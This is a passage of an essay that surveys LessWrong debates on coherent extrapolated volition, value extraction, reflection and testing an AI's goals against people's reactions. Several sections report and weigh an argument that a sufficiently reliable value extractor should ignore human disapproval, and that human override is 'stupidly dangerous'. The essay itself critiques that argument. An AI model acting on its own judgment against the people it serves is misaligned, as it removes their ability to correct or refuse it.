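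The other user then extended the offer to a whole lifetime, which removes the first reason but leaves the second. Someone, again probably TheOtherDave, agreed to wirehead if it gave them more pleasure without giving up anything they valued more. But they could hardly imagine a world where that was true, and they rejected outright the easiest way to make it true, which was to edit them until they valued nothing more than pleasure.

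After the edit, they would be delighted with it. In a stock LessWrong example, someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to murder people. He refuses because he doesn't want anyone murdered and knows what he would do after taking it. It makes no difference to him that his later self would approve. By the same reasoning, a person who wants only to reduce suffering should be wary of philosophers who might talk them out of it. The user who wanted to do what is meaningful, however, had good reason to keep listening.

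Yet TheOtherDave was relaxed about some changes. Around 2016, TheOtherDave recalled having disliked peppers and then finding that they tasted pretty good. The change was startling but "posed no sort of challenge to my sense of self", and TheOtherDave suspected that the same was true of a million other things. They would also accept perfect recall of *Buffy the Vampire Slayer*, even if it changed their opinion of the show. Returning to this discussion after three years, they found that they cared less and less about preserving a self that depended on such judgments.

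Coming to like peppers is an easy case because TheOtherDave presumably wanted to enjoy dinner both before and after, and only the list of vegetables they enjoyed changed. Someone who hates peppers also wouldn't usually mind their future self eating them. But Gandhi minds very much what he would do after taking the pill, and a parent would mind an edit that left them happily indifferent to their children. On this view, a change matters more when the earlier self cares about what the later one will do or neglect. TheOtherDave had agreed that a perfect copy of them would have to preserve their relationship with their husband. If they woke up no longer loving him, he would feel the loss even if they didn't.

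## Whether a machine could know what people want better than they do

Later in the 2012 argument about the boxes, TheOtherDave gave the opponent, who still preferred present values to CEV, a thought experiment. Someone is about to leave Earth on a spaceship for thirty years, and an insane bureaucracy allows only two ways of stocking the food. The traveler can choose all of it right now, with no time to look anything up, or an expert can choose it after analyzing what the traveler's body needs, without asking the traveler anything. TheOtherDave asked how each option would turn out for this traveler and for a hundred others picked at random.

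### Thirty years of food

The opponent chose the expert, as long as the expert knew far more about nutrition than today's specialists. TheOtherDave replied that the expert didn't have to be that good, because a more reliable way of making a decision gets better results, even if it is imperfect and even if the alternative is "ask my own brain and do what it tells me".

Suppose 60 of the hundred travelers would stay healthy on food they picked themselves, and 80 would on the expert's food. Some of the 20 who would get sick on the expert's food might have stayed healthy on food they picked themselves. But a traveler who can't tell in advance whether they are one of those people should still take the expert's food.

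The bureaucracy rules out a third option, which is to read the expert's list and then change it. Changing the list helps only if the travelers are right more often than the expert when they disagree. Suppose travelers overrule the expert in 10 cases out of 100, mostly because of allergies the expert missed. If the expert's food would have kept 3 of those 10 healthy and their own choices keep 6 healthy, the total number of healthy travelers rises from 80 to 83. Now suppose they overrule the expert in 30 cases, mostly because they want more chocolate. If the expert's food would have kept 24 of those 30 healthy and their own choices keep 6 healthy, the total falls from 80 to 62.

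The opponent wanted something close to this third option. Their AI would let people choose for themselves wherever they could recover from a mistake, and offer expert opinion as advice. TheOtherDave favored advice but saw no reason to stop there. People already rely on infrastructure they had no part in building, and TheOtherDave was willing to rely on good decision-making in the same way. The opponent objected that deciding for other people can force them into wrong decisions. TheOtherDave answered that letting them decide can do that too, so if wrong decisions are the problem, the solution is to use whichever process makes the fewest.

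The opponent's better objection was that values, unlike nutrition, may have no agreed measure of success. People who fully understood the human body would mostly agree about whether a traveler was healthy after thirty years. It is much less clear how to count the people whose values an AI had got right. Asking them afterwards wouldn't settle it, because Gandhi would be satisfied after taking a pill that made him want to murder. TheOtherDave's principle compares success rates, so no one can use it to choose between two processes without first defining success.

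By the end of the exchange, they disagreed less than they had seemed to. The opponent accepted that CEV might do better than their own judgment on many subjects, and claimed only that their present preferences were the better choice overall if the two couldn't be mixed. TheOtherDave had mainly been attacking the idea that a process is more reliable because it happens in one's own head. The opponent didn't try to defend that idea, which is hard to defend.

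### Whose values the machine would use

TheOtherDave had also said that there was nothing specific about CEV to object to. A third user objected that some people are jerks. If an AI extrapolates the values of a group of eleven people, and one person's values are irreconcilable with those of the other ten, that person will probably find the result abhorrent. They would do better if the AI extrapolated only their own values.

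TheOtherDave admitted to being sloppy and agreed that this holds for a single agent, but doubted that a person is one. If "Dave" is a shifting alliance of smaller agents, some of them are jerks from the point of view of the rest. For example, the part of a gym member that wants to stay on the sofa might have 20 percent of the influence inside that person and 40 percent among humanity as a whole, in which case it should prefer humanity's CEV to that person's. TheOtherDave concluded that no person could be free of such jerks, because anything without conflicting values would be too simple to count as a human being.

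This is ingenious, but it does little to answer the fear behind the objection. The part of someone that wants to exercise and the part that wants to lie down share a body and both want it to stay alive, while a hostile majority may not want the minority to stay alive.

The opponent had raised a related problem about how much agreement CEV should require. If it requires too much, a small minority who think death is good for people could block a cure for aging. If it requires too little, 99 percent of people could agree to kill the other 1 percent for fun and profit. CEV can't set its own threshold, because it needs one before it can first run. Yudkowsky's rule that blocking agreement should be easier than creating it helps prevent the killing but makes the cure harder to get.

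Supporters of CEV expected most of these conflicts to disappear. One of them thought religious coercion rested on false beliefs and fear, neither of which would survive extrapolation. The opponent replied that anyone confident of this should be equally willing to write a ban on religious coercion into the machine beforehand. The supporter declined, because that would take far more certainty than they had about anything. The answer was honest, but it meant relying on the process to protect people from coercion without being sure that it would.

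### Showing people the result

In January 2014 a discussion of cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them later, turned to AIs that their designers had got slightly wrong. One user asked why the designers wouldn't test an AI's goals before letting it act on them. Someone who was probably TheOtherDave, since the argument closely matches the one about the spaceship, summarized the proposed test:

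1. Run a value extractor on a group of people, G, to get their values, V.
2. Simulate a world optimized for V.
3. Show G the simulation, or ask G about their preferences and compare the answers with it.
4. Decide from the results whether to optimize the real world for V.

TheOtherDave worried that the simulator might be faulty, in which case G would endorse a wonderful world and get an awful one. The other user explained that they only meant to have a program print out what the AI would do in various situations and see whether people endorsed it, not to simulate a whole world. TheOtherDave thought that even a program that passed this test could go wrong once it acted on the real world, but didn't take this as a reason to give up, because doing nothing was even more likely to end in disaster.

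Step 4 was harder, and TheOtherDave had been stuck on it for years. Some members of G would be delighted with the simulated world. Others would have expected more of whatever they hold sacred, but wouldn't feel entitled to argue with a computer. Some would want a trivial change, such as painting the bikeshed yellow. Some would be horrified because what they hold sacred was missing, and others would ask when lunch was. TheOtherDave had no idea whether this would count as a successful test, and saw no reason to expect "mere humans" to endorse V reliably even if it were perfectly correct.

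All of this assumed that CEV works. The other user expected humanity to agree on better health, optional death, tastier food and a house for everyone, and on very little else. TheOtherDave agreed, but set the point aside for the sake of argument. Suppose the members of G would agree on V if they knew more and had grown up farther together, and the extractor has found V. They still might not agree on V today.

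Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) needs people to have deeper values that are easier to reconcile than their surface ones, such as wanting everyone to embrace Jesus Christ or wanting to rule the world. TheOtherDave doubted elsewhere that such deeper values exist. But if they do, TheOtherDave thought, a world that serves them and ignores the surface values should look alien and "probably kind of disgusting" to the people who hold both.

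If the designers drop V whenever G dislikes it, then G's surface values determine the outcome, and there was little point in extracting the deeper ones. If the extractor identifies what G wants better than G does, the designers should ignore G's reaction, and there was no point in asking for it. TheOtherDave compared this to a self-driving car. Once the car is good enough, letting a human driver override it is at best unnecessary and at worst "stupidly dangerous".

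### What a second opinion is worth

The claim that asking G would be pointless is too strong. A less reliable judge can still notice things that a more reliable one has missed, like the travelers with allergies. How useful G's reaction is depends on whether people are more likely to approve of V when it is right. The table, which uses invented numbers, assumes that the extractor is right 90 percent of the time and shows how confident the designers should be in V after hearing from G.

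| Chance that G approves if V is right | Chance that G approves if V is wrong | Confidence in V after approval | Confidence in V after rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 20% | 97% | 77% |
| 40% | 40% | 90% | 90% |
| 30% | 60% | 82% | 94% |

In the top row, G is a worse judge than the extractor, but the designers should still ask G. Suppose a world optimized for the right V is worth 1, one optimized for the wrong V is worth −5, and leaving things alone is worth 0. Without G's opinion, going ahead has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.4, so they should go ahead. If G rejects V, the expected value of going ahead falls to 0.77 × 1 + 0.23 × (−5) = −0.38, so they should stop.

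TheOtherDave's argument requires something closer to the other two rows. In the middle row, people recoil from anything strange, whether or not it is right for them, so their reaction is no evidence either way. In the bottom row, they recoil mostly from the right answer, because a wrong one is more likely to appeal to their surface values, and the designers should worry if G approves. Another comment in the cryonics thread gives some reason to take this seriously. Its writer expected an ideal world to be so different from anything they were used to that everything about it would feel wrong at first. But the user who had proposed the test pointed out that people might also feel this way about a "utopia" of enforced heroin use.

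Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth, and it is hard to see how anyone could find out without an independent way to check V. Makers of self-driving cars can count crashes. The nearest equivalent for values is to test the extractor on questions where people are already sure of the answer. For instance, it should report that parents don't want anyone to torture their children. The designers therefore need people's judgment to find out whether they can trust the extractor, even if they might later trust it over that judgment. The user's proposal to print out an AI's decisions and ask people about them would serve this purpose. However, a machine can pass every easy test and still be wrong about the hard cases it was built for.

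TheOtherDave also treated G's approval purely as evidence about what G wants. A surgeon usually asks a patient's permission before operating, even if the surgeon is the better judge of whether to operate, and most patients would mind not being asked. If the members of G want a say in what happens to their world, a correct V will include that wish, and an AI that follows V must ask them. Discussing the boxes, a user in the 2012 thread similarly suggested that extrapolated values would probably include a rule against overriding people's actual values when the two conflict.

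### How much reflection to allow

The user who had proposed the test pointed out that reflective equilibrium exists to get rid of really stupid ideas, such as wanting everyone to suffer as one has suffered. TheOtherDave agreed, but thought that people only ever approach it, and that twenty minutes in a quiet, air-conditioned room with nutritious food and soothing music would bring them less close than ten years would, or two hundred. At some point the designers have to decide how much reflection they want. More reflection will remove more stupid ideas, but the people who exist now will be less likely to endorse the result, partly because it keeps fewer of their own stupid ideas.

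For example, a devout person might give up a grudge after twenty minutes of calm, and would probably thank the AI for acting on that change. The same person might give up their religion after two hundred years of study, but they might regard that as the loss of their soul.

The other user objected that this assumes people are unlikely to endorse smart ideas. Many ideas, such as life extension and marrying for romance, are hard to think of but easy to evaluate once someone has. This is a good point, since better ideas don't always reduce agreement. The examples are weaker, because the opponent in the 2012 thread was worried about people who would reject life extension, and plenty of parents who arranged their children's marriages would have thought romance a silly reason to marry. Ideas are easy to evaluate when people already share a standard for judging them. A diner who has never thought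 of putting salt on caramel can tell at once whether it tastes good, but many of the changes that reflection brings are to the standard itself.

The same user hoped that a real Friendly AI would understand that people prefer gradual transitions. TheOtherDave thought they were talking past each other, since the question was whether people would endorse V at all, however slowly it arrived. Still, a slow approach might help more than TheOtherDave allowed, because people could approve each step as they came to it and have time to learn from the last one. But a long series of small, popular steps might end somewhere that everyone would have refused to go at the start, and Gandhi would still object to a murder pill if he were offered it in weekly doses.

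### Checking the machine

When TheOtherDave asked whether to trust the extractor or one's own revulsion, the other user recommended treating the extractor like any other scientific procedure. Scientists could run it again on separate samples to see if it gives similar answers. They could also check its inputs and construction, and question the people who built it.

Repetition would catch some errors. If the extractor got completely different values from two random samples of the same town, something would be wrong with the extractor or with the idea that there is a stable answer to extract. But consistent results can still be wrong, like those of a bathroom scale that always reads five pounds too heavy. The user accepted that repetition shows only that the procedure does what its creators specified. They would still have to check that the specification matches what people really want, which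 is the original problem, and repetition can't solve it.

The user also wanted a high standard of approval, which they compared to consent to sex, where active enthusiasm should be the minimum and quiet acquiescence is a strong sign to stop. They thought designers should listen carefully to the people who are horrified and to those who merely defer to the computer, and revise the AI's goals until both groups are enthusiastic.

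This deals well with people who defer to a computer. They would accept almost any V, so their agreement is no evidence that this one is right. But if designers adjust an AI's goals until everybody approves, they may end up with the V that is best at winning approval, and surface values would again determine the AI's goals. Anyone who objects to a trivial detail could also hold up the project indefinitely.

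Once the user understood that TheOtherDave was asking about endorsement rather than speed, they called the question an open problem. They imagined an AI proposing to turn everyone into a moral exemplar. People who secretly like being sinful, even though they don't approve of it, would reject the deal. The user concluded that a Friendly AI has to cater to people's present desires and affections as well as their moral ideals. This seems sensible, though it leaves open which should take priority when they conflict.

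### Newer doubts and a newer proposal

Some critics think the extractor has no single right answer to find. In a LessWrong discussion from around 2024, one of them raised an old objection that what people end up believing can depend on the order in which they hear arguments, or even on their mood. Someone who hears a moving case for animal rights on a good day might become a vegetarian and interpret everything afterwards in that light, but on a bad day they might have ignored it and ended up with different beliefs.

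Supporters replied that an AI can act where the different paths agree and hold back where they don't. One suggested a procedure in which a thousand copies of a thoughtful person live together in comfort and discuss what the AI should do until a large majority agrees on a plan. Slightly different versions of the procedure might choose very different futures, but the supporter would be content with one picked at random. This reasonably answers the worry that there are too many good futures, but it is less convincing to someone who expects many of the chosen futures to be bad.

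Another user guessed that extrapolation is fairly stable at first and becomes unpredictable only when pushed very far. It would then be like a broad valley with many small hollows at the bottom, where everyone can agree which way is down but not where to stop. They recommended moderate extrapolation, a little beyond what humans could manage. If they are right, TheOtherDave's trade-off is less severe, because the most extreme reflection would be the least trustworthy as well as the least popular.

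*Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, an essay from late 2025 or after, proposes replacing CEV. It argues that nobody can tell whether the extrapolation would settle on any answer, or on only one, and proposes defining human values by studying evolved moral intuitions instead. These intuitions rank outcomes only partially. They clearly oppose killing all humans, and they favor fairness, but on many other questions they are weak or absent. They are therefore compatible with many utility functions, though they rule out many others, such as one that values only paperclips.

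The theory is also supposed to predict when people's intuitions will go wrong, particularly in situations unlike those their ancestors faced. The extractor's designers lack an account of human error, which would give them some grounds for deciding when to overrule G. But an evolutionary mistake is one that reduces reproductive success, and people care about many other things. A couple who use contraception so they can travel may leave fewer descendants without being wrong about what they want.

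The author's own example is the moral status of AI. Humans evolved to cooperate with other evolved creatures, which have interests of their own. An AI that people have successfully aligned would care about their well-being instead of its own, so the author considers it a mistake to give it moral weight, and a dangerous one if it leads people to hand power to AIs that aren't fully aligned. The author admits that this feels exploitative, and compares an aligned AI to the cow in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* that says it wants to be eaten. Readers who are appalled are much like the horrified members of G, since they too face a theory that implies they should ignore the feeling. But they at least have an argument to examine, and they can reject it if they care about the cow for reasons unrelated to their own evolutionary success.
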